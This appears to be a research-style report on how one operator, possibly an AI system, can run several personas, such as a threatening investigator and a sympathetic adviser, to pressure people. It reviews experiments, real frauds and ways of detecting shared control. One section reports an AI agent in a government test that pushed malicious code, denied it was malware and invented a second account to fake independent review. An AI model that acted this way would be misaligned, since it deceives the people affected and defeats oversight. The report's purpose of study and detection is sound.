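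The effect of using several personas may also depend on the quality of the arguments. Harkins and Petty found in 1981 that people think harder about a message when it comes from several speakers. Three people were more persuasive than one when they gave three strong arguments, but less persuasive when the three arguments were weak. The speakers were human, but if the finding holds for AI personas, a second persona would be unlikely to help a weak case.

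### Influence without a plan

AI agents can also pull people in one direction without being told to persuade anyone. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of people and agents describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, random pairs of players wrote descriptions separately, then saw each other's description and a similarity score. The researchers varied the share of agents from none to three quarters and measured how alike the final descriptions were.

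| Share of agents in the group | Change in agreement compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | +8% |
| 33.3% | −23% |
| 50% | −15% |
| 75% | +4% |

A few agents helped people agree, but a moderate number made agreement harder. Agreement recovered when agents made up three quarters of the group, though largely on the agents' wording. Groups led by humans used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups led by agents preferred "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

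The agents had this influence partly because they all ran on the same model. They began with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did, which gave the group stable descriptions to converge on. Even when agents made up a third of the group, they supplied 61% of the words in the final descriptions. With a smaller, weaker model, agreement no longer fell, and the agents had less influence on the ideas in the descriptions.

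Players did not know who their partners were, but at first they resisted copying descriptions from those they took to be AI. This resistance weakened as the agents' wording spread through the group. The suspicion that Lee and Lee observed might therefore fade in a longer interaction. However, Chen and colleagues studied a game that rewarded agreement, whereas the shop worker has her own reason to resist.

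### Characters who oppose each other

The experiments closest to the shop worker's situation come from the same group of Japanese researchers. *Influence of Social Relationships on Multiagent Persuasion* (Kadowaki, Kobayashi and Kitamura, 2008) relies on balance theory, the idea that people prefer their likes and dislikes to fit together. On this view, we are comfortable when a friend dislikes someone who is unfriendly to us, and feel awkward when the two get along.

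Sixty students met a pair of animated characters who commented on the students' favourite foods, colours and television programmes. In some pairs, one character shared the student's tastes and the other rejected them. The characters then acted as if they either liked or disliked each other, and recommended items for surviving in the desert. In these mixed pairs, students followed more of the recommendations when the characters disliked each other than when they got along.

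This fits the shop's arrangement, in which the adviser gains credibility by calling the investigator heavy-handed. But disagreeing about television is much milder than accusing someone of theft. Each group also had only ten students, and no group met just one character.

A related experiment by Kadowaki, Fujiwara and colleagues, *Effect of the Number of Agents on Multiagent Persuasion*, did make that comparison. It tested 108 students with one, two or three characters and counted how many of six recommendations each student accepted. Someone choosing at random would accept two.

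| Characters | Recommendations accepted, out of six |
|---|---|
| One, whether or not it shared the student's tastes | 3.92 |
| Two, both sharing the student's tastes | 4.17 |
| Two, both rejecting them | 3.00 |
| Two, one sharing and one rejecting, hostile to each other | 2.50 |

The hostile pair did little better than chance. Its average was significantly lower than that of the two agreeable characters. It was also more than three standard errors below the lone character's, based on the published averages and spreads. An operator would probably have done better with one character than with this pair, even though mutual dislike helped a mixed pair in the earlier experiment.

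The low score is stronger evidence against pairs of personas who openly disagree over what to do than against a harsh and a kind persona who both want the same signature. Whenever one hostile character recommended an item, the other questioned the choice, so students heard a reason to doubt every suggestion. In the contrast tactic, the investigator never tells the shop worker not to sign, and the threats make the adviser's suggestion look better.

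Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues (2018), in *Is Two Better than One?*, came closer to that arrangement, because both characters in each pair had the same goal. Their 209 participants watched short clips in which animated characters recommended films. An older "expert" in formal clothes frowned and pointed, while a young "peer" smiled a lot. Either one character made six arguments to the viewer, or two characters made three each. In a third version, the viewer watched one character persuade another.

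After the clips, people's interest in seeing the film rose by 0.29 points with one character, 0.41 with two, and 0.60 when they watched one character persuade the other. These differences were not statistically significant, although the paper concludes that several characters are more effective. People reported feeling more persuaded by several characters than by one, but this difference only just reached statistical significance.

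Thirty-four people saw a frowning expert and a smiling peer together. Viewers found one version of this pair more persuasive than two peers, but they also found two experts more persuasive than two peers, so the benefit probably came from having an expert rather than from the contrast. The expert also wasn't harsh to anyone, and viewers rated the experts as both more forceful and more helpful.

A harsh tone can also change how people feel without changing what they do. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), 360 people each interacted with one chatbot that asked for a charitable donation. Pessimistic chatbots seemed less trustworthy, less competent and riskier, but personality did not directly affect whether people donated. An experiment on the contrast tactic would need to record whether people signed, because their impressions of the personas might not match what they did.

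### The missing experiment

Researchers have already built most of the parts for a direct test. In *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction*, two small robots tried to influence the same person's guess in a jelly-bean game. In *Scammed by robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel studied whether people playing a gambling game with two robots would think the robots were colluding against them. In *The guilt machine*, a master's thesis, 20 people played guilty or innocent suspects in a theft, and robots asked them questions that presumed either guilt or innocence. None of these set-ups combines a threatening persona, a sympathetic one and a confession.

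A study could repeat the cheating experiment by Russano and colleagues, in which the researchers knew which students had cheated. Two AI personas would then question each student by chat and ask for a signed confession.

In the contrasting version, an "investigator" would accuse the student and set a deadline, and an "adviser" would then offer sympathy and help with the statement. In the neutral version, both personas would ask, in a plain tone, for an account. The personas would make the same request and send the same number of messages in both versions. Half the students in each version would read, in a line above both chats, that one system ran the two personas and that each persona received whatever the student told the other.

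The experiment would have eight groups, one of guilty students and one of innocent students in each of the four arrangements. Two more groups, one guilty and one innocent, could receive the contrasting messages from a single persona.

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Contrasting or neutral personas, common control hidden | The effect of pairing threat with sympathy |
| Common control hidden or revealed, contrasting personas | How far revealing it weakens the tactic |
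| Common control hidden or revealed, neutral personas | General wariness on learning that one system runs both |
| Two contrasting personas or one with the same messages | The effect of the second name |

The neutral personas are needed because telling people that one AI controls the personas might make them less willing to sign anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that this notice reduced false admissions from 30% to 20% with the contrasting personas and from 12% to 10% with the neutral ones. Two points of the ten-point fall would then reflect general wariness, and the other eight would be due to the contrast tactic.

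Researchers would also have to count true and false admissions separately. Suppose the tactic raised admissions from 60% to 65% among guilty students and from 10% to 30% among innocent ones, with equal numbers in each group. The combined rate would rise from 35% to 47.5%. Four fifths of the extra admissions would be false, but an operator who saw only the combined rate might call the system a success. Counting other disclosures separately, such as naming the student who had asked for help, would show whether the tactic also draws out information.

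#### How many people it would take

The experiment would need to be much larger than most of those above. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates at the usual threshold:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. In the cheating experiment, 18% of innocent students confessed when the questioner used sympathy and excuses. Researchers would need about 195 innocent students in each group to detect a rise from 18% to 30%. Four arrangements with equal numbers of guilty and innocent students would take about 1,560 people. Separating the tactic's effect from general wariness requires comparing all four arrangements at once, so detecting an effect of the same size would take twice as many people.

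The experiment by Song and colleagues had only 31 people in each group. With groups that small, researchers could reliably detect a rise from 18% only if it reached about 50%, so a small experiment that found no difference would be poor evidence that the tactic was safe.

#### Whether it would be ethical

The experiment would require agents to do things that researchers usually forbid. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) prohibited its agents from manipulating, deceiving or threatening participants, and specifically from warning them aggressively that they would deeply regret their choices. The investigator would need to say something close to that.

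The experiment is still possible, because students in the cheating experiment already faced a false accusation and an invented angry professor. Researchers could keep the threat that mild, end each session quickly, and explain everything immediately afterwards. Participants could then withdraw their data, as in the chatbot study by Zhan and colleagues. Before the explanation, researchers should ask students whether they suspected that one system ran both personas. Otherwise, students who guessed correctly would count as deceived, and the tactic would look less dependent on deception than it is.

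The result would help show whether it protects users to label which personas share a controller. If revealing common control removed most of the extra false admissions, such a label could protect people like the shop worker. If it did not, she might still sign even when she knew who ran the adviser. The groups with a single persona would matter just as much, because Hilty and Carnevale found similar results in human bargaining when one negotiator played both roles. If one AI persona influenced people as much as two, a rule aimed only at hidden partners would miss much of the problem.

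## Where has one operator already played several people?

Spies, fraudsters and political propagandists have all posed as several people at once. Until recently, they wrote every persona's messages themselves. Some now use AI for the faces, the messages or the first conversation. In July 2026, an AI agent invented a second person without anyone telling it to. These cases show that one operator can keep several personas believable, sometimes for years. They are much weaker evidence about the contrast tactic, because few operators paired a harsh persona with a kind one, and nobody can rerun a real fraud without the harsh persona to see whether it made a difference.

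### A helper and two critics

One attack on a software project combined pressure with help. Lasse Collin maintained xz, a free file-compression program, as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name "Jia Tan" took control of the project over more than two years. Jia Tan began sending small, harmless improvements in October 2021. In April 2022, a "Jigar Kumar" started complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was slow to accept Jia Tan's work, and a "Dennis Ens" joined in. Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest and that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens said he was sorry, then asked why Collin didn't hand over part of the work.

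By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a back door in it that the attacker could use to run commands on some Linux systems.

Jia Tan had roughly the adviser's role for Collin, since accepting more help from this patient volunteer would also quiet the critics. The timeline treats the critics as probable fakes, partly because many of their email addresses had never appeared elsewhere online. The claim that the same operator controlled Jia Tan and the critics is therefore an inference, though a strong one.

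According to the timeline, the pressure also got Jia Tan more control, but the order of events leaves room for doubt. On 19 May 2022, Collin first wrote that Jia Tan might get a bigger role. The timeline lists only one complaint from Kumar and a neutral question from Ens before then, and the harshest messages came in June. The pressure may have hurried a decision that Collin was already making because Jia Tan had been doing useful work for months. That work was also the laborious part of the deception, and an AI system that writes good code could make it much easier.

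### Colleagues who vouch for each other

In other cases, the personas back each other up. Proofpoint's *Look What You Made Me Do* (2022) describes an espionage group that the company believes works for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The group had almost always written to its targets as one person. In June 2022 it began copying other personas into its emails, often using the names of real researchers, so that a second "expert" could reply and make the first seem genuine.

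One email to a specialist in nuclear arms control and a second target at the same university involved four personas. One target replied, then stopped responding. After about a week, the first persona sent a link to an infected document. A few days later, another persona removed the first from the conversation, apologised and sent the same link again. Proofpoint doesn't say whether the target opened it. The company notes that the method takes more effort for each target and puts more personas at risk of exposure. AI could reduce both drawbacks.

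The largest known loss came from a video call. In January 2024, a clerk at the Hong Kong branch of the engineering firm Arup received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting the clerk to a group call about confidential transactions. According to RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, police said the clerk was the only real person on the call. The fraudsters had used AI to make the others look and sound like colleagues. The clerk sent about HK$200 million (roughly US$26 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers.

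The call shows less about AI conversation than it might seem to, because the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance and the clerk never interacted with anyone in it, as the Hong Kong government explained. China Daily (2024) also reported that the fake colleagues avoided talking at length. Apparently, a group of familiar faces can be convincing without answering questions. But the clerk also believed that the order came from a senior executive, which might have been enough to persuade them without the other colleagues.

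*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) describes a similar but more interactive deception, reproducing the account of its target, the main maintainer of the widely used JavaScript library axios. Someone posing as a company's founder invited him to a Slack workspace with channels, company branding and what he took to be fake profiles of staff and of other software maintainers. He then joined a Microsoft Teams meeting with what seemed to be a group of people. A message said something on his computer was out of date, and the "update" he installed gave the attackers control of the machine. They published two malicious versions of axios, which stayed online for two to three hours.

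heise online's *Fake Teams Update* attributes the attack to a group that is probably North Korean. The maintainer's account doesn't say whether the people in the meeting were actors, recordings or AI.

### Scams that pass the victim along

*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two frauds, both very likely run from Cambodia, whose personas had different jobs. The first advertised a dating service to young men in Indonesia. The adverts led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and human scammers using ChatGPT continued the conversation on Telegram alongside automated replies. Once a man trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of tasks. A feed of AI-written announcements congratulated fictitious clients on their bonuses.

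In this scam, the kind persona comes first, an order that failed in Brodt and Tuchinsky's negotiation research. The scammers' own messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of men at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify either figure. If the figures are right, starting with the kind persona can still be profitable when the victim is attached to someone or has already paid. The mentor also promised rewards, so he wasn't simply a harsh partner.

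The second fraud targeted people who had already lost money to scammers. Its operators posed as sympathetic lawyers from at least six invented firms and used a fake website for the FBI's internet crime unit. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered the money, then asked for deposits and fees. They also used fake confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere. The kind persona benefited from distress that an earlier fraud had caused. OpenAI does not say that the same people ran the earlier frauds, so a rescuer may not need a partner to create the fear.

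Some groups can play both kinds of role. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had banned accounts in the Cambodian town of Poipet whose users ran romance frauds and scams in which they posed as police. The report doesn't indicate that they posed as both a lover and a police officer to the same victim.

### Both sides of a public argument

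The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, paid people to pose as Americans online. Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018), in *Acting the Part*, looked for its accounts in 2016 tweets about shootings and the Black Lives Matter movement. They found 29 active in two groups of users who seldom retweeted each other. Twenty-two were in the left-leaning group, which supported the movement, and seven were in the right-leaning group, which opposed it. The left-leaning personas included proud African Americans from Chicago or New Jersey, and the right-leaning ones included white Southern conservatives who liked guns.

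The opposing personas could still serve one goal. The US Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agency's left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both attacked Hillary Clinton during the 2016 election campaign. The left-leaning ones favoured Bernie Sanders or the Green candidate Jill Stein, and the right-leaning ones favoured Donald Trump. But only about 6% of the agency's tweets named Clinton or Trump. Much of the rest built up the personas' credibility or encouraged division.

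The agency's posts rarely passed from one group to the other, so most people probably met personas from only one side. The shop worker, in contrast, meets both, and each persona affects how she sees the other. Retweets of the 29 accounts made up 3.3% of all retweets in the network, which shows that the posts circulated, but *Acting the Part* didn't measure whether they changed anyone's mind.

In May 2016, a Facebook group called Heart of Texas announced a rally against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Another group, United Muslims of America, announced an event at the same time and place. Russian operators ran both groups. According to Houston Press, about 10 people came to the rally and 60 came to oppose them, and the two sides exchanged insults but no blows. Nobody from Heart of Texas itself turned up.

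AI has since made it easier to write for both sides. OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) describes accounts of Chinese origin that used ChatGPT to write posts for and against tariffs, often in the same session. Most of the posts on X got few or no likes or reposts.

In an experiment that became public in 2025, a University of Zurich team used undisclosed AI accounts to argue with people on a Reddit debating forum. The accounts sometimes claimed invented identities and experiences. They did not work together to persuade the same person, so the experiment provides little evidence about coordination.

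### An AI agent that invented a reviewer

In all these cases, people decided to create the personas, but an AI agent made that decision itself during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave agents a hacking puzzle and internet access, and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

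*Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the sequence from AISI's technical paper. The agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of the puzzle. It proposed its change from one GitHub account, and an outside user warned publicly that the code was malware. The agent denied this, then used a second account to say that someone had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. A summary of its reasoning shows that it planned to wait a few minutes so that the second comment would look independent. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

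The agent also emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names. The maintainers never accepted the code. DHInsights' *An AI agent faked identities and doctored its own history* (2026) reports that the agent stopped only when it reached its text limit.

One case can't show how common this behaviour is. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found unauthorised actions in 10 runs, most of them part of this one agent's effort. It is now checking about 40,000 earlier runs. AISI also cannot tell how strongly the agent believed it was dealing with real people. At one point the agent concluded that it was probably on the real internet and carried on, but AISI saw only summaries of its reasoning, which may be inaccurate.

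Experts disagree about how surprising the incident was. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that people built these agents to find ways into software and then gave them permissive conditions, so the agents did what they were asked. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, is more worried. He says AI companies have enormous financial reasons to prevent such behaviour and still can't.

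Mitchell's explanation accounts for the attack on the software better than for the false reviewer. Tricking people is a familiar part of hacking, but nobody had told the agent to do it. An AI system told only to "get a signed statement" might therefore invent a staff adviser on its own. This is speculative, because the shop's system would presumably have its safety filters on and no hacking task to solve.

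### How the operators were caught

| Case | What AI did | How it came to light | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz | No use reported | The developer Andres Freund discovered the back door | *Timeline of the xz open source attack* |
| Iranian espionage emails | No use reported | A security company was tracking the group | Proofpoint |
| Hong Kong video call | Made the faces and voices | The clerk contacted head office days later | China Daily |
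| axios | Not stated | Other developers noticed the malicious versions | Solar Designer |
| Indonesian dating scam | Ran the first chat and wrote later messages | OpenAI examined what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| Black Lives Matter accounts | No use reported | Twitter gave Congress a list of the agency's accounts | Arif and colleagues |
| Posts about tariffs | Wrote the posts and drew profile pictures | Meta gave OpenAI a lead | OpenAI |
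| Invented code reviewer | Created and ran the personas | An outside user recognised the malware, and AISI's monitoring later flagged unusual traffic | AISI |

In these cases, the evidence that exposed the operator came from software, account records or a check with someone outside the deception, not from a target catching a persona in a lie during conversation. The shop worker would probably learn more about whether the adviser was genuine by phoning her union than by questioning the adviser.

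Published cases are a biased sample, however. People who see through a fake usually stop replying, as the arms control target may have done, and nobody writes a report about it. Undiscovered operations are missing too. The list therefore can't show how often such deceptions succeed, or whether several personas succeed more often than one.

### Contrasting roles in ordinary business

The following hypothetical examples involve companies that have a legitimate reason to contact someone and could use AI for more than one role.

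Debt collection is an obvious candidate, since human bill collectors already mix anger with warmth. An "enforcement officer" could warn a debtor about court while a "hardship adviser" offered a repayment plan. Separate teams can be reasonable, because a debtor in trouble needs someone who can reduce the payments. They become a contrast tactic if the adviser's main purpose is to make the officer's demand look like help. The debtor might then tell the adviser about savings she would have hidden from the officer, or agree to pay a debt she doesn't owe.

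In an insurance claim, a "fraud reviewer" might question a reported burglary, and a "claims helper" might suggest settling quickly for 60% of the value. Someone who invented the burglary would gladly accept. An honest claimant might also accept to avoid an accusation, much as innocent students signed confessions in the cheating experiment. The insurer would save money on both, so it would have little reason to find out who was honest.

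A sales chatbot that claims to "ask the manager" could also let the customer talk to a "manager" who refuses a discount while the chatbot argues for it. Questioning the manager wouldn't give the customer independent information, because the same system would write the answers.

Workplace inquiries could produce the same arrangement without anyone planning a contrast tactic. Suppose the shop's owner buys a loss-prevention chatbot from one company and a wellbeing chatbot from another, and both save their conversations to the employee's file. If a manager then tells the wellbeing chatbot to encourage staff to "resolve" open investigations, the employer controls both personas and is using them to close cases. An employee who thinks the wellbeing service is confidential would be making the same mistake as the shop worker.

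### One provider for both parties

One AI company might also supply both sides' representatives in a negotiation. Suppose the shop worker's employer would drop the case against her for £100, and she would pay up to £400 to end it, even though she took nothing. Both would accept any payment between those figures.

An adviser working only for her would not know that the employer would accept £100, and would try to get her the lowest payment possible. A provider running both sides knows both limits. If it serves the employer, it can have the investigator demand £600 and the adviser return with an "agreed" £390. She sees a £210 saving and may be grateful, although the employer would have accepted £290 less.

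The same knowledge could also help the shop worker, because a provider that aimed to split the difference could propose £250 immediately, without threats or a long argument. Human mediators sometimes hear each side's limits in confidence too. They can do so honestly because both parties know the mediator works for neither of them alone, whereas the shop worker thinks the adviser works for her.

Two rival firms can use the same AI model without being under common control, just as they can use the same telephone company, provided that neither can see or steer the other's conversations. Even then, two separate advisers built on one model might both call £250 reasonable because they tend to produce similar judgements, like the agents in Chen and colleagues' shape-description game. The shop worker and her employer could then mistake that agreement for two independent opinions.

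## How could an outsider tell that two personas share a controller?

An outsider who can only talk to the personas or read their writing can rarely prove that they share a controller. The best evidence usually comes from telling one persona something and watching whether the other uses it. Similar timing and writing are weaker clues, although researchers have tested them far more thoroughly.

The outsider might be a regulator, journalist or researcher with a test account in the shop's staff app. This auditor can see what the investigator and the adviser write and when they write it, but not their prompts, their memory or any program that connects them.

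### Timing and content

Websites have long looked for accounts that secretly belong to one person. Kumar and colleagues treated two accounts as linked if they posted from the same internet address, in the same discussion and within 15 minutes of each other, at least three times. They trained a program to recognise linked pairs from their behaviour and writing.

The program's accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen linked pair higher than a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect program gets 1. The program scored 0.90 on pairs but only 0.68 when it had to judge a single account. However, a puppetmaster who used a different internet connection for each account would have counted as two ordinary users, so the figures cover only people who had not hidden their connection. The best clues came from how the two accounts interacted, but the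 shop's personas never write to each other where an auditor can see.

*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) explains that most newer methods look for accounts that do the same things at nearly the same time. But it is hard to know how much similarity to expect between unrelated accounts. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Cuban data of two pairs of accounts. The similarity in hashtag use within each pair was about the same. Chance would produce at least that much similarity less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but over 90% of the time for the more active pair, because accounts that post constantly use most of the popular hashtags.

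One method randomly reassigns hashtags, links and reposts among accounts, while roughly preserving how active each account is and how popular each item is. It then checks how often the shuffled data contain a pair of accounts as similar as the real pair. Across nine known influence operations, the best version had an average AUC of about 0.75. It was almost perfect on a Venezuelan operation but scored 0.34 on an Iranian one, where it tended to rank the operation's accounts as less suspicious than ordinary ones.

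*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compared four definitions of chance across 26 operations. One counted only the period in which accounts were active, while another also allowed for many people reacting to a popular post at once. Coordination should have been easy to detect in 36% to 84% of cases, depending on the definition.

The researchers scored their results with F1, which combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation with the share of the operation's accounts that the method flags. A perfect score is 1. Reposts gave the best median score of any single kind of activity, 0.62, and the median across all kinds was 0.40. The researchers also gave the program the number of accounts to find, which made the task easier.

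In almost every case, the methods found a group of accounts that acted together more than chance would predict, even when the group was not the operation. With all seven kinds of activity combined, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the flagged group belonged to the operation. An auditor who finds a tight cluster of personas therefore still has to show that the accounts don't belong to unrelated people with similar habits.

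Small groups are especially hard to find in a crowd. In the analysis by Iannucci and colleagues, each pair of accounts gets a score that averages zero if the two act independently and rises as their timing becomes more surprising. For a small group of *k* accounts among *n*, no test is reliable unless the group's average score is above roughly

√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

Among 10,000 accounts, this gives about 0.5 for a group of 50 and about 2 for a group of five, so the smaller group has to be about four times as obvious to be detected.

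The shop's auditor already suspects two particular personas, so they don't have to search through many accounts. But these methods detect similar behaviour, and the investigator and the adviser share no hashtags or links and behave differently by design. The main clue left is that the adviser writes a few minutes after the investigator, but this could be innocent. The same stock report might have triggered both messages, or the employer might alert a support service whenever it opens an inquiry.

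An auditor with a test account can at least check the first explanation by waiting a random number of minutes before answering the investigator and seeing whether the adviser's first message arrives later when the wait is longer. If it does, the stock report alone can't explain the timing. This is a proposal, not a published test, and that result would not rule out an open arrangement to support anyone who has just spoken to an investigator.

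### Writing style and model fingerprints

People find it hard to keep up two voices. Kumar and colleagues found that posts from accounts with the same owner were closer in style to each other than to posts from ordinary users. A language model can change its tone much more easily, but it keeps some habits of wording, and researchers use these "fingerprints" to identify which model wrote a text.

This works well when there are only a few candidates. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) describes an earlier program that picked the right one of five chat systems 97.1% of the time. Accuracy was still 88.9% after researchers shuffled the words, so a model's word choice makes up much of its fingerprint.

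*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the fingerprint remains when someone tries to remove it. The program had to choose among models from eight families, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| What the researchers did to the text | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% |
| Had another model paraphrase it | 72% |
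| Cut the opening and ending, formatting, capitals and punctuation | 67% |
| Paraphrased it, then made the same cuts | 56% |

Closely related models were harder to tell apart. When the program had to choose between two versions of Meta's Llama, it was right 61% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Playing a role doesn't necessarily hide the model either. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) had several models analyse political statements in a fixed format and removed any mention of which model was writing. A program trained on these texts identified the model family almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.978 on statements it had not seen. But all the models had the same instructions, whereas an auditor has to recognise one model behind two very different sets of instructions. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists differences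 in system prompts among the things that can disrupt this kind of identification.

#### Recognising the same agent

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes the closest published method to what the auditor needs. The method aims to tell whether two conversations, perhaps with scammers on different websites, came from the same hidden agent. The researchers had an AI "detective" hold ordinary conversations with agents built from six models and various system prompts, and they trained a program to judge whether two transcripts matched.

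With one conversation from each agent, the program had an AUC of 0.77 on prompts it had never seen. At one setting, it recognised 37% of matching agents and wrongly linked about 10% of different ones. With 50 conversations from each, the AUC rose to 0.94, and the program could recognise 76% while wrongly linking 7%. Having another model rephrase every message lowered the AUC by 0.10. Outside the laboratory, after the researchers removed obvious giveaways such as company names and repeated messages, the AUC was 0.87 on five airlines' chatbots and 0.81 on suspected scammers.

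But White and colleagues count two agents as the same only if they share both a model and a system prompt. The investigator and the adviser have different prompts, so a program that worked perfectly would report that they are different agents. The auditor could misread this correct answer as evidence that the personas are independent. The method is better suited to finding one persona operating under several names, such as an "independent" adviser in the apps of ten employers.

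Identifying the model separately avoids this problem. In the same study, another program correctly identified which of the six models was used 98% of the time. If it identified the same model for both of the shop's personas, the auditor would then have to judge how strongly this suggests a shared controller.

#### Why a shared model proves little

Two personas running on the same model is weak evidence that they share a controller, because many unrelated companies buy from the same few suppliers. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a survey in which 162 businesses named their main platform for building AI agents. Of these, 110 named OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Two businesses picked at random from the survey would have about a 17% chance of both having chosen the same one of those three. This is only a rough guide to how often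 unrelated companies' chatbots would run on the same model, because a platform isn't the same thing as a model.

Researchers who study social media face a similar problem with the apps people use to post. According to *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026), popular apps make unconnected accounts look alike, so an analysis has to correct for this before treating a shared app as suspicious. An auditor should likewise give more weight to a match on a rare model, or one that a company trained for itself, than to a match on a popular one.

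Different fingerprints don't rule out a shared controller either. An operator can run the investigator on one company's model and the adviser on another's, and have a single orchestrator decide what both write.

### The planted-fact test

The auditor can test whether information passes between the chats instead of looking for resemblance. In a planted-fact test, the auditor tells one persona a harmless, distinctive fact and checks whether another persona uses it. For example, an auditor posing as an employee might tell the investigator, but not the adviser, that she left the till on Thursday to help a customer catch an escaped parrot. If the adviser later asks who was watching the till while she was chasing the parrot, the detail must have passed between the chats somehow.

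Using this test on AI personas is a proposal, and there seems to be no published trial of it, but the idea is old. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) describes the "barium meal", in which investigators give each suspected leaker a slightly different version of a secret and see which version reaches the newspapers. Mapmakers have similarly added invented "trap streets" to catch anyone who copies their maps.

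In *CanaryTrap*, Farooqi, Musa and colleagues (2020) used the same trick on 1,024 Facebook apps. They gave the apps email addresses they used nowhere else, then watched the inboxes for more than a year. For 16 apps, messages arrived from senders with no recognisable link to the app, which showed that the addresses had reached someone else. An outsider can therefore trace information through systems they can't inspect.

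#### Running it

One conversation is weak evidence, because the adviser might mention leaving the till by coincidence. Tschantz and colleagues prove that looking for a hidden flow of information is the same problem as testing whether one thing causes another, so the auditor can use the ordinary rules of experiments.

The auditor sets up 40 test accounts and randomly picks 20. From these, she tells the investigator about the parrot. From the other 20, the control accounts, she tells the investigator something equally long and odd, such as a story about a customer who paid entirely in foreign coins. The two groups should differ in nothing else. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a drug trial on mice. If the scientist also handles the treated mice more, the handling could explain the result.

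All 40 accounts then send the adviser the same scripted messages. People who don't know which accounts mentioned the parrot read the adviser's replies and decide whether each one uses the detail, following a rule the auditor wrote in advance. The rule should also count questions that make sense only if the adviser knows the detail, because a careful controller might use a fact without repeating it.

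Suppose the adviser uses the detail in 9 of the 20 planted runs and in 1 of the 20 control runs, where it happened to ask whether she had ever left the till. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If telling the investigator made no difference, the adviser would have used the detail in the same ten runs, whichever group they were in. There are about 848 million ways to choose 10 runs out of 40, and in about 3.5 million of these, at least nine of the ten are planted runs. The p-value is therefore about .004 (3.5 million / 848 million). This is a one-sided test, which is reasonable because the auditor predicted the direction before starting.

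The comparison could be spoiled if the system recognises the auditor across accounts and brings up the planted detail, the parrot, in a control run. Tschantz and colleagues met a similar problem when they studied Google's advertisements. In one trial, a browser running alone received 37 different adverts, while one running alongside seven others received 25. The auditor can reduce the risk by inventing 20 different details, planting each in one run and looking for it in one control run.

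#### Choosing the fact

The controller has no reason to pass on a fact it can't use. Farooqi and colleagues chose email addresses partly because marketers and scammers want them. *WiP* (2024), a paper on deceiving attackers, describes an experiment in which students played bankers who could earn a larger commission by improperly sending customers to a private lender. The researchers added tempting fake loan applications to the real ones. When 20% of the applications were fake, the fakes helped the researchers detect every loan the students diverted.

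In the shop example, the auditor's favourite soup would be distinctive but useless to the operator. An unlocked stockroom would interest the operator, but the adviser might ask about it anyway. The parrot story works better because it combines something the operator wants to know, that she left the till, with a detail nobody would guess.

A controller can also defeat the test by keeping the chats separate whenever it suspects an auditor. Tschantz and colleagues raise the same possibility about Google. They also prove that no analysis from the auditor's position can guarantee the right answer, so they use statistics. If the adviser never mentions the parrot, that is some evidence that the personas are independent, but it doesn't prove it.

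A real employee under accusation can't run 40 conversations, and she shouldn't invent details, because a false one in her file could be used against her. But she could tell the investigator something true, harmless and unusual, and see whether the adviser brings it up.

### What each result is worth

A p-value of .004 does not mean that there is a 99.6% chance of common control. It is the probability of such a lopsided result if nothing passed between the chats. To estimate the chance of common control, the auditor also needs to know how common it is among pairs like this one, and how often each kind of evidence turns up with and without it. Bayes' rule combines these figures:

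P(common control | evidence) = P(C) × P(E | C) / [P(C) × P(E | C) + P(I) × P(E | I)]

C means that the personas share a controller, I means that they are independent, and E is the evidence. P(E | C), for example, is the probability of seeing the evidence if they share a controller.

The figures in this example are assumed, because nobody has measured the real ones for AI personas. Suppose 100 of 2,000 pairs of personas (5%) share a controller, and a style match turns up in 95% of those pairs and 40% of the independent ones. That gives 95 matching pairs with a shared controller and 760 without, so only 11% of the 855 matching pairs share a controller.

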